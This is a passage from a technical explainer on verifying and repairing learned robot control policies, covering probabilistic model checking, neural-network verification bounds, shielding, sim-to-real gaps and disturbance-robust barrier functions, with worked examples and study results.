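4. In that state, move probability from more dangerous next states to less dangerous ones.
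5. Return to step 1.

Each change has to satisfy

Σ P_new(s, s′) p_s′ < Σ P_old(s, s′) p_s′

where the values p_s′ come from the policy before the change. In the example, moving 0.15 of probability from the close path to the wide one lowers the left side by 0.15 × (0.1 − 0.005) = 0.01425, and 0.024 falls to 0.00975.

The program gives priority to repairing states near the end of a path. A repair there changes how dangerous the earlier states are, so starting from the front could mean redoing the first repairs.

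Pathak and colleagues prove that a repair does not raise the collision probability from any state and lowers it from at least one. By the condition above, a robot that follows the repaired policy for one step and the old policy afterwards is less likely to collide from each repaired state and no more likely to collide from the others. Following the repaired policy for a second step cannot increase the risk, because after the first step the robot faces the risks just established, which are no higher than under the old policy. The same argument applies to every further step.

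A second theorem shows that when no further repair is possible, the policy has the lowest collision probability that the permitted changes allow. Small steps therefore cannot leave the program stuck with a worse policy. To prevent ever smaller changes, the proof requires each change to a state to move at least a fixed amount of probability, or as much as the limits on that state allow.

Both results assume that no transition appears or disappears. A repair can make the close path very unlikely but cannot remove it, so the policy stays stochastic.

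The algorithm also works best when the probabilities in one state can change without affecting any other state, as they can in a policy stored as a table. A neural network uses the same weights in every state, so making it avoid the close path in one state may change what it does in others. In *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics*, Majd, Clark and colleagues repair the network itself by solving an optimisation problem that includes the safety constraints.

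### How well the repair worked

Pathak and colleagues tested the algorithm on a robot that had learned to cross a square grid to a target without entering "fatal" cells. They aimed to reduce the probability of ending in a fatal cell to 0.001, and stopped any program that had not finished after 2,700 seconds.

| Grid | States | Probability before | Probability after | Transitions changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
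| 48 × 48 | 2,305 | 0.159 | 0.001 | 621 | 2 s |
| 128 × 128 | 16,385 | 0.150 | 0.001 | 640 | 24 s |
| 256 × 256 | 65,537 | 0.130 | 0.000 | 888 | 193 s |
| 512 × 512 | 262,145 | 0.168 | 0.101 | 480 | Time ran out |
| 512 × 512, checked every 20 repairs | 262,145 | 0.168 | 0 | 1,760 | 167 s |
| 1,024 × 1,024, checked every 100 repairs | 1,048,577 | 0.105 | 0.036 | 2,400 | 407 s |

On the three smallest grids in the table, the risk fell more than a hundredfold. The program changed 3.5% of the transitions on the smallest grid and 0.2% on the 256 × 256 grid, so most of each learned policy stayed the same. Nearly all the running time went to model checking and choosing the next state to repair, and almost none to changing the probabilities.

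Running the model checker less often made the 512 × 512 grid manageable, although the program then made more changes than necessary. On the largest grid, the program finished within the time limit but left the risk at 0.036, 36 times the allowed maximum. The paper counts this as a repair that finished in time, but an engineer would have to reject the policy.

These results are good evidence that the algorithm can repair a policy within a given model. They are weaker evidence about reaching, because a robot on a grid has only two coordinates and no joints, and the paper doesn't report how often the robot still arrived at its target after the repair.

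### Too many states, or too few

Halving the cell width in a two-dimensional grid multiplies the number of states by four. For a seven-joint arm, halving the spacing between joint angles multiplies it by 2⁷, or 128. Ten values per joint give ten million states, more than the 6.5 million in the largest chain that Pathak and colleagues repaired, which came from a messaging protocol. Twenty values per joint give 1.28 billion, and neither count includes joint speeds or the obstacle's position. The hand-made actions on the iCub avoid this growth, but somebody has to design them for each kind of task.

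The problem with coarse states is that a repair can make the chain's collision probabilities wrong. Suppose one state covers every hand position in a 5 cm square beside the obstacle. A hand that enters the square from the left never collides, and one that enters from the right collides 20% of the time. If the simulated reaches came equally from both sides, the chain's collision probability for that state is 0.1. If a repair elsewhere then sends 90% of reaches in from the right, the true probability rises to 0.18, but the chain still uses 0.1. The proof that a repair never increases the risk applies to the chain, and in this case it would not hold for the arm.

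A square that does not record where the hand came from can break the Markov assumption that model checking depends on. Pathak and colleagues suggest learning with U-trees, which divide up the states according to recorded experience instead of fixing them in advance. A U-tree could split the square in two once the data show that its sides behave differently. This reduces the design work but requires enough data in each part to detect the difference.

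### Probabilities estimated from samples

The model checker's arithmetic is exact, but its input probabilities are estimates. Suppose the figure of 0.005 for the wide path comes from five collisions in 1,000 simulated reaches. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0.0016 to 0.0116. At the upper end, the repaired policy collides with probability 0.016 instead of 0.00975, and even a policy that always takes the wide path exceeds the limit of 0.01. Confirming that 0.00975 is below the limit would take more than 250,000 simulated reaches along the wide path.

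Repair makes this uncertainty worse because it sends the robot where it has less experience. If the original policy takes the close path 95% of the time, 1,000 recorded reaches include only about 50 along the wide path. The chance that none of those 50 ends in a collision is 78%. The chain would therefore probably show no risk of collision on the wide path, and the repair program would use that path without penalty. Engineers can prevent this by making the simulated robot try every action a minimum number of times, however rarely the policy would choose it.

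Since the probabilities come from a simulator, an engineer might prefer to run the policy there 100,000 times and count the collisions. This is simpler than model checking and needs no discrete states. It is probably the better way to check a single finished policy whose collisions are not too rare.

The chain is more useful than counting collisions for rare events and for repeated changes to the policy. If a collision requires three independent mishaps, each with a probability of 0.01, it happens once in a million reaches. Measuring that rate by counting would take millions of runs, but calculating it from the chain takes about 10,000 recorded attempts at each step. After a repair, the same recorded transitions can be used to evaluate the new policy. It makes sense to use the chain to find and repair the dangerous choices, then run the repaired policy in the continuous simulator to check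 the predicted rate. Neither method detects errors in the simulator.

### The reward a repair gives up

The greedy algorithm is designed to keep the total change in the policy's parameters small, but it does not measure how that change affects the task. For example, moving 5% of probability away from the only action that grasps the cup counts as a smaller change than moving 10% between two equally good detours. Pathak and colleagues acknowledge that the method can take rewards into account only heuristically and to a limited extent.

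In the path example, the loss is small. The close path earns 0.05 more than the wide one, so cutting its share from 20% to 5% lowers the average reward by 0.0075 per reach. The loss could be much larger in a longer task, because a robot diverted early on may never get near the cup. Checking the success formula again after each repair would reveal this problem but not fix it. If the repaired policy fails that check, the engineer can retrain the robot with a different reward.

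### From the factory to the home

The group next asked what happens when an owner changes a robot's behaviour. *A Case for Robust AI in Robotics* describes one robot and one person who share a workspace. The robot watches the person work and has to learn when to step in, either to finish the task alone or to help.

In the factory, experts record a trainer's movements, let the robot learn in a simulator built from that data and check the resulting policy against the PCTL requirement. If the policy fails, they change the reward and repeat the training. In the home, the robot collects new data from its user, who may also adjust the reward to suit their preferences. The robot then learns again in simulation, and the software checks the new policy. If the user's changes have made it unsafe, the software tries to repair it and deploys the repaired policy only if it passes another check. Otherwise,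 the software resets the robot.

*Testing a learn-verify-repair approach for safe human-robot interaction* (2015) tested this process on a more realistic case than the group's earlier ones, which it describes as relatively simple and confined. It examines whether model checking can confirm a negligible probability of collision with the person, and whether repair works after the user has tuned the robot. *A Case for Robust AI in Robotics* states that existing methods could not yet handle such settings in a fully satisfactory way.

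Checking again after every change is a good rule for any robot that keeps learning, but in a home the check is limited by its data. A model built from one user's movements does not cover a visiting child who reaches for the same cup, and the robot would still pass the check.

### Recent uses

In *Evaluating probabilistic model checking tools for verification of robot control policies*, Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella (2016) compared COMICS, MRMC and PRISM using real and simulated robots on tasks that included reaching. Other researchers have since taken up parts of the approach. In *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta use counterexamples to refine a trained policy until it meets a safety specification.

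*Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) uses the Markov chain while the robot is operating. The robot helps a person put on a jacket, and the main hazard is that the garment snags. The chain has only ten task stages, such as "potential snag" and "abort". The requirements include that the probability of aborting is at most 0.1 and the probability of finishing is at least 0.9.

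Before the robot starts work, PRISM and a related tool, PARAM, produce formulas for the probabilities of reaching particular stages, with the transition probabilities left as variables. During dressing, the software only has to insert the latest estimates, which is much faster than running a model checker. It updates each estimate by

p_new = [c₀/(c₀ + k)] p₀ + [k/(c₀ + k)] m

Here p₀ is the original estimate, k is the number of new observations and m is the share of them in which the transition occurred, weighted towards recent ones. The constant c₀ sets how much weight the original estimate has relative to the new observations.

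The same update would work for the path example. Suppose the collision probability on the wide path starts at p₀ = 0.005, with c₀ = 1,000. If three of the next 100 reaches along that path end in a collision, and all the reaches count equally, the estimate rises to 0.0073. The repaired policy's overall probability becomes 0.0119, and the software would report that it no longer meets the limit. By then the robot has collided three times, which is acceptable if a "collision" means a snagged sleeve, but not if it means striking a person. Rafiq and colleagues evaluated the formulas over ranges of values, so their results do not show how often the complete system would prevent harm.

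Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, return to checking a finished policy. Their method combines a Markov decision process, a trained policy and a PCTL formula into a model for Storm, a newer model checker. The method accepts policies from any learning algorithm as long as the Markov assumption holds. On several benchmarks, they compared it with a simpler check that follows only the policy's most probable action in each state. In the path example, the simpler check would cover only the wide path and give a collision probability of 0.005, while the policy's true probability is 0.024.

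## Verifying neural network policies

Most reaching policies are neural networks with continuous inputs, so nobody can check them one state at a time, as is possible with the iCub's Markov chain. Verification software instead takes a whole set of inputs, such as every distance between 0 and 30 cm, and calculates a range that is certain to include every command the network could output for that set.

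Open-loop verification checks whether the network outputs a forbidden command for any input in a given set. Closed-loop verification checks whether the arm enters the obstacle at any point during a reach, in which each command changes the next input. Engineers usually want the closed-loop result, but it requires a model of how the arm moves, and errors in the calculation can build up from one command to the next.

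### Bounding a single command

Suppose a tiny network sets the speed at which the hand of the two-link arm approaches the obstacle:

v = 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.1)

Here x is the hand's distance from the padded disc in metres, and v is the approach speed in m/s. The function ReLU, which many networks apply in every neuron, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The hand approaches at 0.2 m/s until it is 10 cm from the disc, then slows in proportion to the remaining distance. For x between 0 and 0.3, v therefore stays between 0 and 0.2. A person can see this from the formula, but verification software has to prove that v never exceeds a limit such as 0.25.

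The quickest method is interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper bound through the network. The first term lies between 0 and 0.6 and the second between 0 and 0.4, so their difference lies between −0.4 and 0.6. This range is correct but too wide to prove the limit, because its upper bound combines x = 0.3 in the first neuron with x = 0.1 or less in the second, although both receive the same x.

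To fix this, the software has to split the input at x = 0.1 and keep x as a symbol. With the split alone, interval arithmetic still gives −0.2 to 0.6 for the upper part. Above 0.1, both neurons are active and v = 2x − 2(x − 0.1) = 0.2. Below 0.1, only the first is active and v = 2x, which is at most 0.2. Together the two cases give the true range.

Each neuron that can be either active or inactive may double the number of cases. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, put the worst case at 2ⁿ pieces for n neurons, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a network of 300. Most software therefore replaces the bent ReLU function with a straight band that contains it. If the neuron's input y lies between l (negative) and u (positive), the band is

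ReLU(y) = [u/(u − l)]y + e, with e between 0 and −ul/(u − l)

The second neuron's input lies between −0.1 and 0.2, so its slope is 2/3 and e is at most 0.067. Substituting the band into the network gives v = (2/3)x + 0.133 − 2e, which lies between 0 and 0.33.

A set in this form is a zonotope, which is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. It improves on an interval because the formula for v still contains x. Kochdumper and colleagues use polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products of those numbers, so they can follow a curve. In the example, their quadratic band for ReLU is about half as wide as the straight one.

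| Method | Lower bound on v | Upper bound on v |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| Zonotope | 0 | 0.33 |
| Quadratic band | −0.03 | 0.27 |
| Split at 0.1, with x kept as a symbol | 0 | 0.20 |

Only the last row proves the limit of 0.25. Practical tools compute quick bounds for a set of inputs and, if these are inconclusive, split the set in two and try again on each half. Kochdumper and colleagues tested this on ACAS Xu, a group of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons, and the five proofs they report took between 0.16 and 0.43 seconds.

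Another approach needs only samples and a limit on the function's steepness. The slope of the example network never exceeds 2. If software evaluates it at 31 points 1 cm apart, no input is more than 0.5 cm from a sample, so v cannot exceed 0.2 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.21. Manganaris and colleagues describe a method of this kind that estimates the steepness of a whole trajectory's safety score. If the estimate is too low, the proof can be invalid without anyone noticing.

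### A check that 752 of 780 navigation policies failed

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) applied open-loop verification to policies for the TurtleBot 3, a small wheeled robot. Each policy is a network with nine inputs (seven laser distances, plus the direction and distance of the target), two layers of 16 neurons and three possible actions (forward, left and right). The team trained 780 policies with three learning algorithms and kept only those that succeeded in at least 96% of training attempts.

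The solver Marabou searches for an input that meets given conditions and leads to a forbidden output. In one study, the conditions described a robot with an obstacle just ahead and free space to one side, and the forbidden output was "forward". If Marabou finds such an input, the engineer has a concrete failure to examine. If it proves that none exists, the policy never outputs "forward" under those conditions.

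Of the 780 policies, 752 could drive into an obstacle in this way. The team also checked for endless turning on the spot, and only two policies passed all six checks. One of those two needed twice as much distance to the obstacle ahead as the other before it would move forward. A reaching arm with that kind of caution might never reach a cup beside a bottle.

The solver considers every combination of sensor readings that meets the conditions, including some that may never occur in a real room, so a violation does not mean that the robot often crashes. Still, the researchers reproduced flaws of this kind on a physical TurtleBot. A faster search that follows the network's gradient towards a violation found only 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations, missing a third.

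Checking one command usually took seconds. Checking a full circle of 12 turns usually took a few hours, because the solver had to handle 12 copies of the network at once. Of all the queries, 9.6% reached the 12-hour time limit, and all of these were for 12 turns. Even this was possible only because the robot turns by 30 degrees, the same as the angle between neighbouring laser beams. After a turn, six of the seven readings move along by one place, so the solver did not need a map, but an arm moving among obstacles has no such pattern.

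### From one command to a whole reach

Closed-loop verification software starts with a set of possible states. It finds all commands the network could give for those states, works out everywhere the arm could go before the next command, and repeats the calculation from the resulting set. If none of these sets touches the obstacle, the reach is safe from every state in the first set.

Suppose the hand in the example starts between 9 and 11 cm from the padded disc and receives ten commands a second. The true distance after each command is x − 0.1v. The table gives the range in centimetres.

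| Commands | Interval arithmetic | Zonotope | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 to 11.0 | 9.0 to 11.0 | 9.0 to 11.0 |
| 1 | 7.0 to 9.2 | 7.1 to 9.0 | 7.2 to 9.0 |
| 3 | 3.6 to 6.8 | 4.5 to 5.8 | 4.6 to 5.8 |
| 6 | −0.1 to 5.4 | 2.3 to 2.9 | 2.4 to 2.9 |

After six commands, interval arithmetic can no longer rule out that the hand is inside the disc, even though it used the exact range of v at every step. It does not track the link between distance and speed, so it combines the nearest possible hand position with the speed for the farthest one. The error carries into the next step, and the computed range widens while the true range shrinks. The zonotope keeps this link and loses almost no precision.

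Zonotopes do not remove the problem altogether. Each step encloses the true set in a simpler shape, and the next step starts from that whole shape, including the excess. Researchers call this the wrapping effect. If a square turns by 45 degrees, for example, the upright box around it has twice the area. Ten such steps would enlarge the area about a thousandfold. Arms turn at every joint, and curved or branching sets of commands make the fit worse.

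Kochdumper and colleagues used polynomial zonotopes to verify most of a set of simulated benchmarks with two to 12 state variables, taking 1 to 13 seconds for each. The largest, an aircraft with 12 state variables and a network of three layers of 100 neurons, took 7 seconds. Another tool took 29 seconds to verify it, and a third tool could not. But the polynomial zonotope method failed on a benchmark with two state variables that another tool verified in 3 seconds, so the number of variables is only a rough guide to how hard a benchmark is to verify.

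Engineers can sometimes avoid multi-step calculations by proving a barrier condition for a single command. The example network never commands more than 2x, so each command leaves at least 80% of the hand's distance to the disc. A hand that starts outside the disc therefore stays outside after any number of commands. Here an open-loop proof answers the closed-loop question, but only because the barrier function is obvious. Manganaris and colleagues describe methods based on barrier functions as the most scalable in their survey, though limited to requirements like staying in a region or settling at a target. A barrier function learned from data also needs a proof, because it may violate the barrier conditions in some states.

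### Bounding the probability of failure

Motors and sensors sometimes fail at random, which makes it impossible to prove that nothing can go wrong. The finite-state checking used for the iCub handles probabilities, but a coarse state can hide a dangerous spot by averaging over it. Bacci and Parker's *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead uses the worst case within each state.

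Their software starts with a box of possible states and splits it until the network chooses the same action throughout each piece. It then applies a model of the system to each piece and encloses the resulting states in a new box. PRISM then finds the highest failure probability over all choices of piece. For the earlier square beside the obstacle, this method would report at least 0.2, the collision rate for hands entering from the right, instead of the average of 0.1.

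The tests used two simulated tasks, a pendulum and a cart that balances a pole, with networks of three layers of 64 neurons. Each action had a 20% chance of happening twice. The calculation covered seven time steps and took about 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the cart. Seven commands would cover only 0.07 seconds of the G1's three-second reach. The method also gives only upper bounds, so a high bound may mean that the policy is dangerous or just that the boxes are too large.

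### Controllers that use camera images

A camera adds thousands of inputs, and describing how each pixel will change when the robot moves is impractical. *Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) therefore verifies a simpler controller and measures how much the real one differs from it.

In one approach, researchers train small networks to imitate an image-based controller, using physical quantities such as angle and speed as inputs instead of pixels. Standard software calculates the sets of states the system can reach under the small networks. The researchers then run both controllers from randomly chosen starting states and record the largest distance between the two trajectories in each pair of runs. They widen the calculated sets by a margin based on those distances.

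The margin comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs no assumption about how the distances are distributed. With k sample runs and a permitted error rate of α, the margin is the nth smallest distance, where n is (k + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For 60 runs and an error rate of 5%, this is the 58th smallest. A new run from a starting state chosen in the same way then has at least a 95% chance of staying within the margin.

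On three simulated tasks with two or four state variables, the method confirmed 72 to 79% of the starting regions that simulation showed to be safe, and at least 97.9% of the regions it approved were safe. Each task took about six hours. A second version, which compares the controllers' commands instead of their trajectories, confirmed fewer safe regions in every task.

This is a weaker claim than a proof, because the robot can still fail from some starting states. It also no longer holds if the robot meets starting states that differ from those in the sample, such as a table with more clutter near the cup. An error rate of 5% would exceed the limit of one collision in 100 reaches used earlier. Lowering the rate to 1% requires at least 99 sample runs per region.

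### How far this is from a humanoid arm

| Study | System | Network | Commands covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir and colleagues | Wheeled robot, 9 inputs | 2 layers of 16 | 1 | Seconds |
| Amir and colleagues | Same | Same | 12 | Usually a few hours |
| Kochdumper and colleagues | Aircraft, 12 state variables | 3 layers of 100 | Whole benchmark | 7 seconds |
| Bacci and Parker | Cart and pole, 4 state variables | 3 layers of 64 | 7 | 30 minutes |
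| Geng and colleagues | Cart and pole, 4 state variables | Image network, imitated by small ones | Whole task | 6.4 hours |

The G1 reaching policy described at the start has 21 inputs. Halving the range of every input once makes 2²¹ boxes, or about two million. One processor would need about a week to check them at 0.3 seconds per box, and the boxes would still be far too large for a useful proof. Geng and colleagues divided each of the cart's four state variables into five ranges, which made 625 regions. Doing the same for the angles and speeds of seven joints would make about six billion regions, without including the position of a bottle.

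The arm's geometry also makes verification harder. Verification tools usually take requirements that are linear in the network's outputs, such as "v is at most 0.25". Whether a joint command moves the forearm towards the bottle depends on the arm's pose, so the coefficients of a requirement on that motion vary within every box of joint angles. But the limit on how far one command can shift a joint needs no proof about the network, because the G1 software already enforces it.

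When a policy uses cameras, it is hard to define the set of inputs that a proof should cover. Two depth images of only 64 by 48 pixels contain 6,144 numbers. A proof that has to cover every combination of these numbers will fail on images that no real scene could produce. Limiting the proof to realistic images requires defining which images are realistic. The collision-avoidance policy for the Digit humanoid has a memory, so its next command depends on earlier images as well as the current ones.

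A more practical design uses one component to estimate the gaps and a small network to turn them into commands. The engineer can then try to prove that the small network is safe if the estimates are accurate to within, say, 2 cm. In the example, overestimating the distance by 2 cm would let the hand move up to 2 cm into the padded disc, which already includes 2 cm for sensing error. The proof does not cover a bottle that the cameras miss.

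Verification methods are still far from handling humanoid robots, according to the 2026 survey by Manganaris and colleagues. Methods that calculate sets of states step by step have mostly succeeded in small simulated domains, such as quadrotors and simplified cars, because they need very accurate, deterministic models. Many tools accept only fairly shallow networks of simple layers. Researchers have begun work on transformers and diffusion models, which are larger and now common in robot learning, but these remain hard to analyse.

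According to the survey, run-time monitoring has succeeded on real one-armed and two-armed robots. It checks for signs of failure while the robot works and can hand control to a person. It scales better because it doesn't require a proof in advance. Engineers can also search for starting states that lead to a collision, which works for large networks and needs few assumptions. For a camera-based humanoid policy, such a search is probably a better use of time than attempting a proof, as long as nobody treats an unsuccessful search as evidence that no failure exists.

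### Running the filter only where the proof failed

A partial proof can still be useful if the robot has a safety filter. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses verification to find the inputs for which a policy is safe by itself, and runs the filter only for the others. The filter, or "shield", enforces a set of logical rules.

The software first splits the input space into boxes and tests samples from each. Marabou then tries to prove that every box without a known failure is safe, and the software marks a box as unsafe if Marabou finds a failure in it. For a simulated point robot, this left about 60,000 unsafe boxes on average. Comparing the robot's input with all of them at every step would take too long, so the software merges them into fewer, larger regions. These may include some safe inputs, but the only effect is that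 the filter runs more often than necessary. The method also includes a step that compresses the regions into a logical formula, which the team left out of the run-time tests because it made them slightly slower.

The point robot's policies have eight inputs and two layers of 16 neurons. Five of the best policies had no collisions in 100 random trials, but Marabou found unsafe inputs for each. The formal proofs took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy on a computing cluster. The table compares computing time during operation with the computing time of the policy alone.

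| Robot | Filter always on | Guided filter | Share of steps with guided filter active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 31 to 40 times | 13 to 22 times | 29 to 45% |
| Wheeled robot | 4.4 to 4.8 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times | 1.3 to 62% |

For the wheeled robot, Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal proofs to save time, so there is only statistical evidence that its "safe" regions are safe. Policies also differ so much that an engineer can't predict the saving before doing the analysis.

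Switching off a barrier-function filter in regions where the policy is proven safe would save little computing time, because such filters already run fast enough. It could, however, keep the filter from slowing the hand when the policy's own command is safe. Skipping a check that simulates a braking motion for every command would save more computing time, since that check took up to half of the available time for the simulated ARMAR-6.

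The requirement would have to be stricter than the one for the point robot, which only forbids a step longer than the distance to the obstacle. That robot can stop between steps, but a hand moving at 0.5 m/s needs another 2.5 cm to stop. If the proof covers only the next command, the hand could leave a proven region too fast for the filter to stop it. The engineer therefore has to prove that every command in the region leaves the arm in a state from which the filter can still keep it safe.

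## What a guarantee from simulation is worth on the physical robot

A proof of safety covers the robot and surroundings that its model describes. The physical robot always differs from the model, a difference called the sim-to-real gap. For example, the fallback loop of Kiemel and colleagues is only as reliable as its background simulation, and engineers need to measure that simulation's accuracy on the physical robot.

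### How the robot departs from its model

| Difference | Assumption it breaks | Effect in the two-link example |
|---|---|---|
| Actuator delay | The arm responds within 0.05 s | A delay of 0.1 s adds 2.5 cm of travel at 0.5 m/s |
| Tracking error | The joints move at the commanded speed | An error of 0.1 m/s at the hand uses 4.4 cm of the margin |
| Flexing joints | The joint sensors show where the hand is | A flex of 0.02 radians at the shoulder moves a hand 0.5 m away by 1 cm |
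| Contact | No outside force acts on the arm | The velocity error has no fixed limit |
| Camera calibration | The measured obstacle position is within 2 cm of the true one | A camera turned by 2 degrees misplaces an obstacle 1 m away by 3.5 cm |
| Hidden obstacles | The model contains every obstacle | The filter keeps no margin around the missing one |

Once engineers have measured delay, tracking error, flexing and poor calibration, they can allow for them with a larger margin. Contact and hidden obstacles are harder to allow for because neither has a maximum error that a margin could cover. *VLPSA* (2026), which filters the commands of learned arm policies, describes how, in simulation, the joints stop following their commanded velocities once the arm touches something, and the resulting error can push the arm further into the object.

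Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026, *Into My Arms*) encountered several of these differences on AIREC, a humanoid on a mobile base. They used reinforcement learning in simulation to teach it to lift a person from a bed into a wheelchair, then replayed the learned motions on the physical robot with a 15 kg mannequin. The simulator calculated motor torques with a simple formula, but the team did not know the exact equations used by the physical robot's controller. The mismatch grew with joint speed, so they replayed the motions at a third of the original speed.

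The simulated wheelchair was fixed in place, and some policies learned to push on it hard enough to tip a real one. The team prevented this by enlarging the wheelchair's collision shape in the simulator. They could not keep the robot's own safety system from stopping it, which happened often while it was lowering the mannequin and several joints were near their limits. The same replayed motion sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. Since the robot did not react to what happened during a replay, these trials are little evidence of how the policy itself would cope with the differences.

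### A velocity error beside the obstacle

Suppose the barrier-function filter protects the hand of the two-link arm with α = 2, but the hand's actual velocity can differ from the commanded velocity by up to 0.1 m/s. In the worst case, the whole error points at the obstacle. The filter blocks any command to move closer once the hand reaches the edge of the padded disc, 0.20 m from the obstacle's centre, but the hand still drifts inwards at 0.1 m/s.

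Inside the disc, the filter commands a retreat that gets faster as the hand goes deeper. The drift ends when the retreat speed equals the error. If r is the distance from the obstacle's centre, this happens when

α(0.04 − r²)/(2r) = 0.1

The solution is r = 0.156 m. The hand is 4.4 cm into the 7 cm margin and 2.6 cm from touching the obstacle. A 2 cm error in the obstacle's position could reduce this gap to 0.6 cm. A velocity error of 0.2 m/s would reduce r to 0.124 m, which is less than the 0.13 m at which the hand hits the obstacle.

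Slowing down helps if the error shrinks with speed. If moving at a third of the speed reduced the error to a third, the hand would stay at least 0.184 m from the centre. A larger α also helps in theory, because the filter then commands a faster retreat. With α = 10 and an error of 0.1 m/s, the closest distance is 0.190 m. However, a larger α also makes the filter's commands change more abruptly, which can increase the tracking error.

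### A collision probability that is too low

An error in a probability can undo a policy repair. The repaired policy from the iCub section takes the close path in 5% of reaches, and its calculated collision probability of 0.00975 is just below the limit of 0.01. That calculation used the simulator's collision probability of 0.1 for the close path. If the true value on the physical robot is 0.2, the policy's collision probability is

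0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.005 = 0.01475

The robot then collides in about 15 of every 1,000 reaches, which exceeds the limit. A repair that left more room below the limit would have kept the robot within it despite the error. If the robot takes the close path in only 2.5% of reaches, its overall collision probability is 0.0099, even when the true probability of a collision on that path is 0.2.

In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well safety rates in simulation predict those on a physical Franka arm. They tested three policies in four settings, with 30 simulated and 30 physical runs of each combination. The policies were large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motion. The team had fine-tuned them on demonstrations, without reinforcement learning.

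| Rate compared | Correlation between simulation and physical robot |
|---|---|
| Task success | 0.91 |
| Success without a safety violation | 0.88 |
| Safety violations | 0.09 |

Ranking the policies by how often they finished the task safely gave the same order in simulation as on the physical robot, but the violation rates in simulation did not predict the physical ones. The same kinds of mistake occurred in both, such as knocking an object over before opening a drawer. Chance explains some of the mismatch. If a policy's true violation rate is 20%, the rate measured in 30 runs typically differs from it by about 7 percentage points. The simulated scenes also matched the physical ones only approximately.

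Engineers should therefore be wary of treating a simulated safety rate, such as the 99.95% from *FAITH*, as an estimate for the physical robot. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robot manipulation, warns that task success can transfer to hardware even when safety does not. For example, a robot may still place objects accurately while exceeding its force limits.

### Barrier functions that allow for disturbances

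In *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, Kolathaya and Ames (2018) developed a way to calculate how far an error can push a system outside its safe set. In earlier work with barrier functions, small sensing errors took vehicles out of narrow lanes, and delays caused collisions between flying robots. Engineers usually added a buffer, but they had no theory for choosing its size.

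A system is input-to-state safe if a disturbance of limited size can push it only a limited distance outside the safe set. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) requires the system to stay within an enlarged set that grows with the largest disturbance, δ, and equals the original safe set when δ is zero.

An ordinary safe controller may not have this property. Kolathaya and Ames give the example

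ẋ = −x + x²u

where x must not exceed 2. The command u = 0 is safe because x then shrinks towards zero. But if x starts at 2 and a constant disturbance of 1 is added to the command, x grows without limit. With the command u = −x² instead, x stays at or below 2 + δ²/4, which is 2.25 for the same disturbance.

For a robot whose software sets velocities, the corresponding barrier condition is

∇h·v ≥ −αh + ‖∇h‖²/ε

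where ε is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. A velocity error of at most δ can lower ḣ by at most δ‖∇h‖. The new term offsets this loss, except for a remainder of at most εδ²/4, because ‖∇h‖²/ε − δ‖∇h‖ can never be less than −εδ²/4. Therefore

ḣ ≥ −αh − εδ²/4

and a hand that starts in the safe set keeps h ≥ −εδ²/(4α). A smaller ε makes the enlarged set smaller, but it also keeps the hand further away when there is no error. The table shows this for the two-link example with α = 2.

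| ε | Closest distance with no error | Closest distance with an error of 0.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter | 0.200 m | 0.156 m |
| 10 | 0.224 m | 0.170 m |
| 6 | 0.245 m | 0.181 m |
| 4 | 0.283 m | 0.200 m |

Setting ε to 4 keeps the hand out of the padded disc despite the tracking error. But the target is only 0.25 m from the obstacle's centre, so an arm without that error could no longer reach it.

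In joint coordinates, the extra term also depends on the arm's pose. It is larger when a small error in joint speed would quickly reduce the gap, so it can protect an outstretched arm more than a folded one. It does not cover errors in locating the obstacle, which change h itself and still need a separate margin.

### The test on a whole humanoid

In *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, Lee and colleagues used this condition on TOCABI, a 1.8 m humanoid with 33 joints. One controller turns the desired movements into joint velocities, which the filter corrects. A second controller calculates the torques needed to make the joints follow the corrected velocities while keeping the foot contacts stable. The filter treats any remaining difference between commanded and actual motion as the disturbance.

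In simulation, the researchers made the robot's links 20% heavier than in the controllers' model and commanded both hands to move in circles that passed through the torso. An ordinary barrier filter failed to prevent about half of the collisions, regardless of α. With ε = 10, the new filter prevented all of them for values of α up to 30. At 35 and above, the commands became jerky near the boundary and collisions returned. They also became more frequent as ε increased.

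The robot weighed 102 kg in reality but 96 kg in its model. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset and motion trackers guided its hands to move paper cups past a box and into a basket. When the person steered the right hand towards the box with ε = 30, the filter prevented a collision, and it did so again in three repeats. With ε = 50, the barrier value fell below zero in all three trials, and the modelled shapes of the hand and box overlapped by up to 8 cm.

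The box was 10 cm wide and 6 cm high, but the filter treated it as a sphere with a radius of 11.5 cm, so some of the overlap was not contact. Still, at the deepest point, the 6 cm sphere around the hand came within 3.5 cm of the obstacle's centre. The sides of the box were 5 cm from its centre, so a hand approaching from the side would probably have hit it.

These trials are direct evidence that the filter can work on a physical humanoid and that a poor setting can make it fail. They do not establish a safe value of ε for other tasks. For the same disturbance and α, raising ε from 30 to 50 increases the theoretical limit on intrusion by only two thirds, so the person's commands may also have contributed to the different outcomes. The team chose the settings by trial, starting with low values and raising them, so the theory can't be used to calculate how far the hand could enter the unsafe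 region.

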